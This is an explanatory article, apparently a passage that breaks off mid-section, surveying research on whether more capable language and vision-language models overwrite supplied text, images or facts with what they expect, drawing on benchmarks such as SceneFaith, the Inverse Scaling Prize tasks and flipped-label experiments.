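# Do more capable AI models overwrite their inputs with what they expect?

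## What it means for a model to overwrite its input

Language models, and vision-language models, which also take images, do much of their work on material supplied to them, such as a photograph, a scanned page or a contract. They sometimes overwrite this material, meaning that their output replaces what it contains with something to which they assign a higher probability. For example, a model may correct the spelling when it transcribes a misspelt sign, or give a remembered fact instead of the one in the document. Researchers call this rewriting, over-correction or semantic hallucination. They disagree about whether it decreases or increases as models become more capable. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and concerns text in images.

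In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Shu, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed a sign reading MOTEL to MMOTEL and another reading PULL to PULLa, but models still answered MOTEL and PULL. Qwen2-VL and similar models read coherent text well, but when small changes made the text meaningless, they often answered with a plausible word that was not in the image. The team also scored models separately on meaningful and meaningless text from two test collections, OCRBench and ICDAR 2015, and took the results as evidence that models frequently answer with what they expect to see.

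A model can read meaningful text more accurately than meaningless text without overwriting either. Anyone who knows English can use that knowledge to fill in a half-hidden letter of HOTEL, but not of a licence plate. A model can also misread a meaningless string without turning it into a plausible word. Comparing models with people is more informative. Shu and colleagues built TextHalu-Bench, a test of 1,740 samples with many isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, scored 45.3. People also have strong expectations about spelling, but evidently they can still read what is there.

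### When the input sets the standard

In some tasks, the supplied material determines the correct answer, even if the material is wrong. Transcription is the clearest case. Similarly, a model copying a serial number, a surname or a line of code should reproduce it exactly. A model that answers from a supplied passage should give the passage's answer, and a model that describes an image of a dog with five legs should report five legs. Input fidelity is how closely an output preserves what the supplied text, image or recording contains, including its errors. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) apply this standard strictly. They scramble text before turning it into a page image, and they count the scrambled string as the right answer even where it is nonsense.

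Whether overwriting is a fault depends on the task. *ReViCo* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can find and correct errors in photographed text. One of its images shows containers of black vinegar with a sticker bearing the character 处 (chù, "place"). The correct character is 醋 (cù, "vinegar"), which a model can infer from the containers. GPT-4o made the correction, but QwenVL-32B did not. If the task had been transcription, GPT-4o's answer would have been wrong.

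A model's prior is what it has learned in training to expect before it processes a particular input. Saying that a model "expects" something means only that it assigns a high probability to it. A model overwrites its input when it replaces supplied content with something it assigns a higher probability to. Misreading is an error caused by poor perception of the input, without the influence of a more probable alternative.

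*When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) turns this difference into a scoring rule. Its benchmark, SceneFaith, has 781 generated images, each with a deliberately misspelt word in a scene that suggests the usual spelling. If the sign reads "ieopard", the answer "ieopard" counts as Literal, "leopard" as Canonical, and anything else as Other. On clear images, 15 models gave the Canonical answer 26.35% of the time on average. Of 100 Other answers the researchers checked, two-thirds were near misses in spelling, and most of the rest contained extra text.

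The rule classifies outputs but doesn't identify what caused them. A lowercase l looks much like a lowercase i, so a model that misreads one as the other could output "leopard" without relying on its vocabulary. Models "corrected" swaps of those two letters more often (59.78%) than other swaps of similar-looking characters (37.17%). Cheng and colleagues accept that either misreading or correction could explain the difference.

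Older software for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into machine-readable text, can misread its input without overwriting it. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered words on rendered pages and found that traditional OCR restored the original word in 0% of cases, while most vision-language models restored a substantial fraction. But *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, describes an older system called DocTR that keeps the writers' spelling mistakes and adds recognition errors.

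When the input contradicts a fact, rather than a spelling, that the model learned in training, the usual term is "knowledge conflict". For example, a hospital memo might give this year's dose limit while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode last year's. Researchers call the information stored in the weights "parametric knowledge".

A model's capability is how well it performs across tasks, and its size is its number of parameters, or weights. The two often rise together, but a smaller model can score much higher than a larger one. On TextHalu-Bench, Mini-Monkey, whose language model has 1.8 billion parameters, scored 46.5, while LLaVA-NeXT, whose language model has 8 billion, scored 27.9. A claim that "bigger" models overwrite more is therefore different from a claim that more capable models do. Skill at reading odd strings also need not follow general skill. Mini-Monkey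 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on TextHalu-Bench, but GPT-4o beat it by 85.9 to 74.8 on AI2D, a test about scientific diagrams.

### Where expectations come from

Some of a model's expectations are stored in its weights. Models train largely on text that makes sense, and they come to favour it. In the Uruguayan documents, Surya, which corrected less than the other vision-language models in the comparison, often read ambiguous marks on Spanish pages as English words. The pages gave it no reason to expect English, so the preference presumably came from training. These expectations can concern word order or spelling, which *Reading or Guessing?* tests separately. One test shuffles whole words, and the other scrambles letters inside words without changing the word boundaries.

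*LinguDistill* (2026) describes a training method that strengthens a vision-language model's language prior and is meant to restore its linguistic ability. Its analysis of failures covers 172 items that the new model got wrong and a comparison model with a weaker language prior got right. The new model turned some non-words into real words and paraphrased some text that it should have copied. On meaningless strings, it failed 11 of 50 items. Because the 172 items were selected as ones on which the new model did worse, they illustrate a kind of error but do not show whether the method did harm overall.

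The context around an item is a separate source of expectation. A typical vision-language model turns an image into visual tokens, joins them to the tokens of the prompt, and passes the whole sequence to a language model, which writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and every token already written. Nearby text, the surrounding scene and the part of the answer already written can therefore all change the probability of a word, even when the pixels showing that word stay the same.

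To test the scene's effect in SceneFaith, Cheng and colleagues painted everything outside the target box grey, left the target unchanged, and ran four models again. Canonical answers fell from 29.58% to 11.01% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from 44.43% to 24.33% for Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, an Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash started lower and ended below 3%. Literal answers rose by similar amounts, so the models mostly switched from correcting the word to reading it as written.

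Painting the surroundings grey removes clutter as well as meaning, which may have made the target easier to see. To avoid that problem, a further experiment used 150 pairs of scenes, with the same patch of text pasted into both scenes of a pair. One scene suggested the usual word, and the other suggested an identifier to copy exactly. Across 11 models, the average rate of Canonical answers was 11.15% in the scenes that suggested the usual word and 6.85% in the others. The surroundings did have an effect, but a much smaller one than the masking results would suggest. Qwen also still "corrected" a quarter of targets on a grey background, which must be due to something other than the scene, either expectations in the weights or misreading.

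### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how expectation and perception combine. For two candidates, the expected form and the printed form, it reads:

P(expected | input) / P(printed | input) = [P(expected) / P(printed)] × [P(input | expected) / P(input | printed)]

"Input" here means the pixels or tokens of the item itself. The ratio of P(expected) to P(printed) is the prior odds, which is how many times more likely the expected form is than the printed one before looking at the item. These odds also depend on context. For example, a dolphin beside a sign raises the odds that the sign says "dolphin". The remaining ratio compares how well the pixels or tokens fit each form. If the left-hand side is above 1, the expected form is more likely than the printed one.

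Suppose a page contains the misprint "prbolem". The numbers that follow are invented. A weak model assigns prior odds of 10,000:1 in favour of "problem", because people hardly ever print "prbolem". The pixels, as the model perceives them, favour the misprint by 1,000:1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives odds of 10:1 for "problem", so the model overwrites the misprint. Now suppose there are two stronger models, one with especially good perception and one with especially extensive knowledge of language.

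| Invented model | Prior odds for "problem" | Evidence for "prbolem" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10,000:1 | 1,000:1 | 10:1 for "problem"; overwrites |
| Strong, better perception | 100,000:1 | 1,000,000:1 | 10:1 for "prbolem"; faithful |
| Strong, richer language | 1,000,000:1 | 100,000:1 | 10:1 for "problem"; overwrites |

The two strong models improve on the weak one in both prior and evidence, yet they behave in opposite ways. The model with the richer language gained a factor of 100 on each term, so the gains cancel and it behaves exactly as the weak model does. The change in overwriting depends only on the balance between the two gains. If capability strengthens both terms, whether overwriting will rise or fall cannot be determined from theory alone.

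Context can also change which reading is more probable. If the other words on the page make "problem" a hundred times more likely, the faithful model's odds go from 10:1 for the misprint to 10:1 against it, even though the pixels are the same. A better language model may not have a prior that favours "problem" more strongly. It predicts more accurately how often people misspell words and which misspellings are most common, and that could raise the probability it gives to "prbolem".

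Models' behaviour moves in the directions this calculation predicts, whether or not they carry it out. When Cheng and colleagues blurred the target text moderately, which weakens the evidence, all 15 models gave Canonical answers more often, and the average rate rose from 26.35% to about 37%. Under strong blur, the rate reached 43% to 61% in the four models they tested. They did not fully check that people could still read the blurred words, so some of the rise may reflect guesses at illegible text.

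To estimate the prior, they used DistilGPT2, a small text-only language model, to score how much more likely the usual spelling was than the printed one. This score is in effect the logarithm of the prior odds. Models gave the Canonical answer 20.47% of the time on the fifth of images with the lowest scores and 38.03% of the time on the fifth with the highest. Once the analysis controlled for this score, the likelihood of the usual spelling alone had no clear association with rewriting. The formula implies this, since it contains only the ratio. The correlation is modest (0.255), and DistilGPT2 is a stand-in for priors that the researchers could not inspect. Bayes' rule also fixes how much weight the prior should get relative to the evidence, whereas a developer may be able to adjust that weight.

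### Correcting the text after reading it

The odds describe a model that infers the wrong text. A model may also identify the printed text correctly and still output what it infers the writer meant, much as a typist corrects a slip in a handwritten letter. The odds on what is printed then no longer decide the answer. A model could favour "prbolem" by a million to one as the printed form and still write "problem", because it has treated the task as recovering what the writer intended.

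SceneFaith contains an apparent example. When Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking is shown a sign reading "uher", it repeats the printed string in its written reasoning, questions it, and answers "usher". The Instruct version, which answers without such reasoning, returns "uher". Cheng and colleagues warn against reading too much into such reasoning traces. They use "rewriting" to describe only the output, without implying that the model first recognised the printed text.

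A model might output "usher" because it inferred the wrong text, or because it read the text correctly and then corrected the spelling. A sharper image or a closer crop should help with the first problem but would do little for the second, which needs a clearer instruction. The SceneFaith prompt told models to return only the text inside the red outline and did not mention spelling mistakes, so a model that corrected them could have been following a reasonable idea of what the user wanted. However, *When Low CER is Not Enough* reports that a model may correct some spelling errors in a document and leave others as they were, which is evidence against a consistent policy of correcting them. We would expect this uneven correction if the chance of a change varied from word to word, though a model that tried to correct every error and missed some would produce the same pattern.

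There are four main views of how overwriting relates to capability. The first is that more capable models overwrite more, because their expectations strengthen faster than their ability to track the input. The second is that more capable models follow their input better, because their perception and instruction-following improve faster than their expectations strengthen. The third is that training matters more than capability, so two equally capable models can differ widely depending on what their developers taught and rewarded. The fourth is that overwriting is often right, because the expected form is frequently what the writer meant or what is true.

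## The view that more capable models overwrite more

The first view starts from how language models learn. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token of an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The argument then runs:

1. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to likely text.
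2. Larger models learn likely text better, partly by memorising it.
3. The stronger an expectation is, the stronger the evidence has to be to defeat it.
4. Therefore, unless perception or instruction-following improves faster than expectations strengthen, overwriting increases.

The second premise has good support. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, cite work by Carlini and others in which models ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of the training data. Models memorise repeated passages at a much higher rate than passages that occur once, so expectations should be strongest for famous quotations and stock phrases. Factual knowledge also grows with size. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, asked models to complete sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is". Across six kinds of fact, accuracy rose from 13% to 53% in the Pythia family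 between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and from 28% to 64% in Alibaba's Qwen3 base models between 0.6 and 14 billion.

The third premise is Bayes' rule in words, and the results on SceneFaith's misspelt signs fit it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects results that show how the evidence affects models' answers. When researchers only swapped a name in a passage, models gave the memorised answer 47% of the time. When another team supplied fluent passages arguing for a contrary answer, models gave that answer 96% of the time. In a third experiment, with 50 to 100 passages, models gave the memorised answer in under 3.6% of cases. The experiments used different models and questions, so the quality and amount of evidence may not explain the whole difference.

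The first premise is complicated by the fact that pretraining rewards text that is likely in its context, and the context includes the prompt. If a prompt asks for a quotation with an altered ending, an ideal predictor would expect the altered ending. McKenzie and colleagues accept that models might learn which contexts call for closer attention to the prompt, but they think it equally possible that information from pretraining will increasingly dominate the output as models fit their training data better. Theory doesn't settle which will happen. Opponents of the first view expect the prompt to dominate, and they point to experiments in which larger models learned deliberately flipped labels from examples.

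### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance on a task worsens as models get larger or train with more compute. In 2022 McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such tasks. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The results are now dated, since they come from models released between 2019 and 2023, most of which had only been through pretraining. But they remain the original evidence for the first view, because the organisers attributed inverse scaling on four of the winning tasks to a "strong prior", meaning that models relied too much on what they had learned in pretraining and too little on the prompt.

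One of the four, Resisting Correction, tests exact copying. The prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input and some sentences copied correctly. It ends with a sentence that has an error, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and a partial copy that stops just before the error. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to "prios" and "priors". The task has 7,344 examples, some with grammatical errors or altered quotations instead of misspellings.

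Memo Trap tests whether a model can change a familiar phrase when told to. One of its 936 prompts reads: "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow". The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to "heavy" and "fonder". People find the task easy, and contract workers agreed with the intended answer on every example they checked.

The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta's OPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and unreleased models from Anthropic, each in several sizes. Their training compute spanned more than five orders of magnitude. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the error and larger ones corrected it more often. OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla showed signs of recovery at their largest sizes, but only Chinchilla's largest model beat its smallest. On Memo Trap, most model families got steadily worse with size. OPT improved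 a little at its largest sizes but still scored below chance.

Two further results support the view that more capable models overwrite more. The decline on Resisting Correction was steeper in the GPT-3 and Anthropic models that had received further training on human preferences. Such training is supposed to make models better at following instructions, but here it seems to have made them worse at following a very simple one. The organisers also tested Anthropic's models at intervals during pretraining. In the larger models, accuracy on Memo Trap rose at first and then fell as they saw more text. Each model's size stayed constant, so the fall must have come from the additional pretraining.

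But the two tasks support different premises. Copying a misspelt word takes almost no knowledge, so a small model can do it, and a larger model that corrects the word copies less faithfully. On Memo Trap, a small model that hasn't memorised the quotation has little preference for either ending, so it scores about 50% without following the instruction. Larger models score lower once they know the quotation. That supports the second premise, that expectations strengthen with size, but it doesn't show that larger models are worse at following instructions.

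Both tasks do have an advantage over tests with images. The model receives the misspelling as exact tokens, with no blur or awkward lettering, so poor perception is unlikely to explain the errors attributed to "priors".

### Larger and later models

The trends changed at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*) gave the prize tasks to Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. They also tested the effect of adding one worked example to the prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy for the two tasks above and for Redefine, another strong-prior task. A Redefine question might redefine π as 462 and then ask for its first digit. Guessing would score about 50%.

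| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| with one worked example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| with one worked example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| with one worked example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

With the original prompts, the largest model did worse than the smallest on all three tasks, as the first view predicts. But the smallest model had trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. Among the three models with equal training data, fidelity on Resisting Correction improved with size, but performance on Redefine still got worse.

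A single worked example removed most of the problem without changing the weights, and therefore without changing anything the model had memorised. The larger models could evidently follow the prompt, and the example made it clearer that they should. Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, which for Memo Trap is reciting the quotation. On their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. They call this speculative and did not test it. If it is right, the exception in the argument's fourth step applies once models are large enough, and overwriting increases only over a middle range of sizes.

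GPT-4, from 2023, does not fit that account well. OpenAI sent McKenzie and colleagues results for GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version of it. Both scored below chance on Memo Trap, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Both models were nearly perfect on prize tasks about logical inference and simple algebra, so the failure was not general. OpenAI supplied no score for Resisting Correction, although the organisers show one example in which GPT-4 corrects the spelling.

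There is less evidence on newer models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran both tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, but it varied the length of their reasoning, not their size. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) still uses Memo Trap to test knowledge conflict. Not every case of inverse scaling involves overwriting. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues found 375 comparisons in which a smaller vision-language model beat a larger one from the same family on some category of question, but they did not establish why.

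Computer code provides a stricter test of the same idea, because the correct answer follows from the rules of the language. Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions, so that "print" measures length and "len" prints. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 1,000 functions from public repositories, placing such a swap before each one. It compared the probability each model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to code that accounted for the swap. Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability in every case.

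In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models assigned a higher probability to the same mistake. The correlation between size and loss, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for OPT. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialise in code, showed no clear trend. The GPT-3 and OPT results support the premise about expectations, but they can't show that overwriting becomes more frequent in larger models, because accuracy was already zero at every size.

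The closest recent parallel to Memo Trap uses riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer only requires counting days. Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

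The team also measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it had higher odds of solving the original (an odds ratio of 1.43) and lower odds of solving the altered version (0.76). Memorisation of individual riddles is therefore still linked to overwriting in models from 2026. The link between capability and overwriting is less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 91%, and its accuracy fell the least on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6, also among the strongest models of its time, was one of the two whose accuracy fell the most.

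### When a passage contradicts a remembered fact

A passage given to a model may conflict with what the model learned about the world in training, rather than with a familiar wording. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) first asked eight models questions without supporting text to find out what each one remembered. They then repeated the questions with three passages that contradicted the model's answer. The passages were false if the model had been right and correct if it had been wrong.

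The team's main measure, the memorisation ratio, is the percentage of cases in which a model kept its remembered answer, out of those in which it relied on either its memory or the passages. The table gives this ratio for two question sets, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA.

| Model | Right answers kept, NQ | Wrong answers kept, NQ | Right answers kept, TriviaQA | Wrong answers kept, TriviaQA |
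|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 3B | 7.2 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 9.8 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| FLAN-UL2 20B | 7.1 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 10.3 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 15.9 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.1 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.5 | 17.5 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 18.1 | 50.7 | 19.6 | 39.4 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that capable models lack confidence in their correct memories and persist in their incorrect ones. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little competence in a subject to overestimate their ability. The description fits ChatGPT, which on NQ kept half of its wrong answers when shown correct evidence and gave up more than four-fifths of its right answers when shown false evidence.

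The evidence from the other models is much weaker. In the three families with two sizes, the larger model kept more of its wrong answers in five of six comparisons, but the increases were between one and five percentage points. Only ChatGPT showed a large gap, and it differed from the other models in training as well as capability. Each model's wrong answers also came from a different set of questions. ChatGPT answered far more questions correctly than FLAN-T5, so the ones it got wrong were unusual, and some may have had disputable official answers. In every other cell of the table, models followed the passages more often than their memories.

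Fouilhé and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 31 models from four families. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. (A value of 1 would mean that the order by size and the order by reliance on memory were identical.)

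Part of this correlation exists because the small models hadn't learned the facts being tested. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so the prompt had no learned answer to contradict. The correlation was 0.81 for book authors, but 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which nearly all models except the smallest could name. Size therefore still has a moderate effect when the prompt contradicts something the model has learned.

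That effect is also fragile. Rewording the question shifted one model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points, far more than most differences between model sizes. The third premise, that models rely more on memory for frequently mentioned facts, did not always hold either. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries, but in the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation was about zero. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model with enough training data may store even rare facts so firmly that frequency no longer matters.

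Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, deal better with missing knowledge, because they count only facts that a model gets right when nothing contradicts them. They took 3,462 facts and expressed a false version of each in 19 ways, from plain assertion to sarcasm. After a false statement that London is the capital of France, for example, they asked the model whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. Answering yes to London and no to Paris counted as following the context, and the reverse counted as following memory. The context-following rate is the share of cases in which the model followed the context, leaving out those in which it answered yes to both questions or no to both.

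The models were from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. In Llama 3 and Gemma 3, the context-following rate tended to fall as size increased. The fall was clearest in Gemma 3, whose smallest instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow instructions) accepted almost every false statement. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the rate stayed high and roughly flat at all sizes, except when the statement cited a source or reported somebody's belief. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models store more knowledge and so have stronger priors. This repeats the second premise, but Qwen3 models also gain knowledge as they grow, and their behaviour hardly changed.

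Fouilhé and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3, where size had a stronger effect than in the other families. The difference may come from facts that small models don't know. The smallest Qwen3 base model recalled only 28% of the facts, and Fouilhé and colleagues kept the unrecalled ones in their correlation, while Du and colleagues removed them. The studies also used different forms of question, and wording alone can change the result a lot. Either way, Qwen3 isn't clear evidence for the first view.

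### Stubbornness or good judgement?

Even if context-following declined consistently as models became more capable, that would not show that they misreport their inputs. Every statement in the test by Du and colleagues was false, and the questions were about the world. A model that answers "Paris" after reading that London is the capital of France has given the true answer without misreporting the statement, which it might copy exactly if asked. A test of input fidelity would need questions about what the text says, such as which city it names as the capital.

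Because the statements were all false, the score also can't distinguish a model that has become better at detecting falsehoods from one that has become harder to correct. Fouilhé and colleagues use football to show why this matters. Argentina held the men's world title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model with older training data should accept a prompt that reports Spain's victory. But it should reject false claims that someone has planted in its input. If a test includes only one of these cases, a model can score well by always accepting its input or always rejecting it.

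The results show some signs of judgement. Across the 16 models that Du and colleagues analysed, hedged claims and reports of another person's belief ("My brother believes...") persuaded models less than average, and appeals to authority persuaded them more. In Gemma 3 and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the differences between kinds of statement grew with model size, so the larger models were at least more selective. But some of the most persuasive forms gave no reason to believe the claim, such as commands to remember the false fact and sentences phrased as if to a small child.

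The results from Jin and colleagues are harder to excuse in this way, because their experiment included correct passages. A model with good judgement would keep its right answers more often than its wrong ones. The two FLAN-T5 models did so on both collections. ChatGPT, which had much more knowledge, kept its wrong answers more often than its right ones. When it kept a wrong answer despite correct evidence, its answer was both false and unfaithful to the passage. This is the best evidence that resistance to context can be a fault, though it depends heavily on one model that is now several generations old.

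The charitable reading doesn't apply to *Resisting Correction* or the swapped Python names, because the prompt alone determines the right answer. No fact about the world makes "priors" a correct copy of "prios". In these cases the first view is about fidelity in the strict sense, but they also have the oldest data. Results about conflicting facts may not transfer to them. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict with parametric knowledge impaired performance on every kind of task except those that required no knowledge, which would seem to include plain copying.

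A more recent model also shows the opposite fault, letting its input override what it knows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks it was meant to answer from its own knowledge, but 33.7% when a plausible but contradictory passage was added. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, so this drop is evidence against the view that greater capability simply makes a model's expectations harder to override.

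## The view that more capable models follow their input better

The second view holds that capable models can set an expectation aside when the prompt calls for it, just as someone who knows how to spell "problem" can still copy out "prbolem" on request. Its supporters count this ability as part of capability, and they think it grows faster than the expectations do. On this account, small models are the ones that fail to override their priors, because they have learned what usually comes next but can't infer from the prompt that this case is different.

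Pretraining gives some reason to expect more capable models to follow their input better. It rewards text that fits its context, and some contexts, such as contracts with defined terms and rulebooks for invented games, give ordinary words special meanings. Words have their usual meanings almost everywhere else, so a small model may gain most from learning those, while a larger model has capacity left to learn the exceptions. This explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence from models of different sizes.

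### Flipped labels

The original evidence concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models examples with the labels swapped. For instance, they marked every favourable film review in the prompt "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", then asked the model to label a new review.

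The team scored answers against the true labels, so a low score meant that the model had followed the examples. A model that normally gets 80% right would still score 80% if it ignored the swap, and 20% if it flipped every answer. A score of 50%, which is chance on these two-way tasks, is harder to interpret. The model may have stopped relying on the labels' usual meaning without adopting the new one, or it may follow each about half the time. Only a score clearly below 50% shows that the examples have overridden the prior.

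Each prompt contained 16 examples of each class, and the results are averages over six tasks. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, went as low as 31%. The small models' accuracy barely changed. The GPT-3 models, the largest of which had about 175 billion parameters, fell to chance but no lower, so the team classed all of them as "small".

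In a second experiment, the team replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the task from the examples without any conflict from the labels' usual meanings. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM 8B and 62B scored at about chance, and PaLM 540B scored well above it. Some small models therefore fail to follow flipped labels partly because they can't learn the rule from the examples, regardless of how strong their priors are.

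The PaLM comparison is the best controlled because the three models had the same training data and procedure. OpenAI never disclosed the size of text-davinci-002 and trained it differently from GPT-3. Further training on instructions can also undo the effect. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained this way, did not score below chance at any size.

The same behaviour can also be described as distractibility. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) gives a theoretical account in which small models concentrate on the most important features of the data and larger ones cover more features. Larger models can therefore pick up an unusual pattern, but noise also distracts them more easily. If the swapped labels were a clerical mistake, the model that ignored them would have been more useful. The experiment measures how strongly a model responds to its input, and whether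 a strong response is desirable depends on what the user meant.

### Whether small models can flip

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested this on newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that such models cannot flip their labels, because pretraining has fixed the meanings of words like "positive" too firmly for a few examples to change. For tasks that need unusual labels, the paper recommends other methods, such as symbol tuning, a form of fine-tuning.

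The main statistic behind this conclusion is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. But the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. These always differ, so a model would score zero however it answered. The accuracy figures are more useful, and the table gives them for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Model | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 flipped examples |
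|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 | 90.7 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 90.7 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.2 | 91.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 93.1 | 63.0 |

Every model scored lower with flipped examples than with correct ones, so the labels affected all of them. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored well below 50%, which counts as overriding the prior by Jerry Wei and colleagues' standard. Size doesn't predict the results within this range, since Gemma 3 4B was less affected by the flipped labels than the 1B or 12B model.

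Eight examples may also be too few. The base Llama model's accuracy was 78.5% with one flipped example, 83.4% with two, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, so it was still falling fast when the experiment stopped. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks, although they learned less from additional examples than the best models did.

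The claim that small models can't flip is therefore too strong. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 flipped a task with eight examples, while GPT-3, with about twenty times as many parameters, reached only chance on average with 32. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the ability depends on more than size.

Small models can follow their examples too closely. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on labelling short descriptions of animals as "cat" or "dog". When all eight examples in the prompt had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or lower. With a balanced mixture of labels, it was between 51% and 86%. In another version, the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", and four models gave the word "dog" a probability below 0.2%. The models failed to tell which features of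 the examples mattered and copied whatever words were in the answer position, rather than relying on what they knew about dogs. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, did so as completely as the smallest.

### A redefined week

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated the new rule in the prompt, whereas flipped-label experiments require the model to infer it. They told the model that the calendar had been redefined, listed the days in a scrambled order such as "Wednesday, Monday, ..." and added that "the normal order does NOT apply". They tested models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

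Their main measure looks inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. David and Fomin asked 36 questions about each day, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, about three-quarters of the way through the network, and averaged them. This gave one point for each day. They then measured the distance between every pair of points and compared it with the number of steps between the two days in the new order. Since the week repeats, the number of steps between positions i and j in a cycle of N items is:

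steps = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

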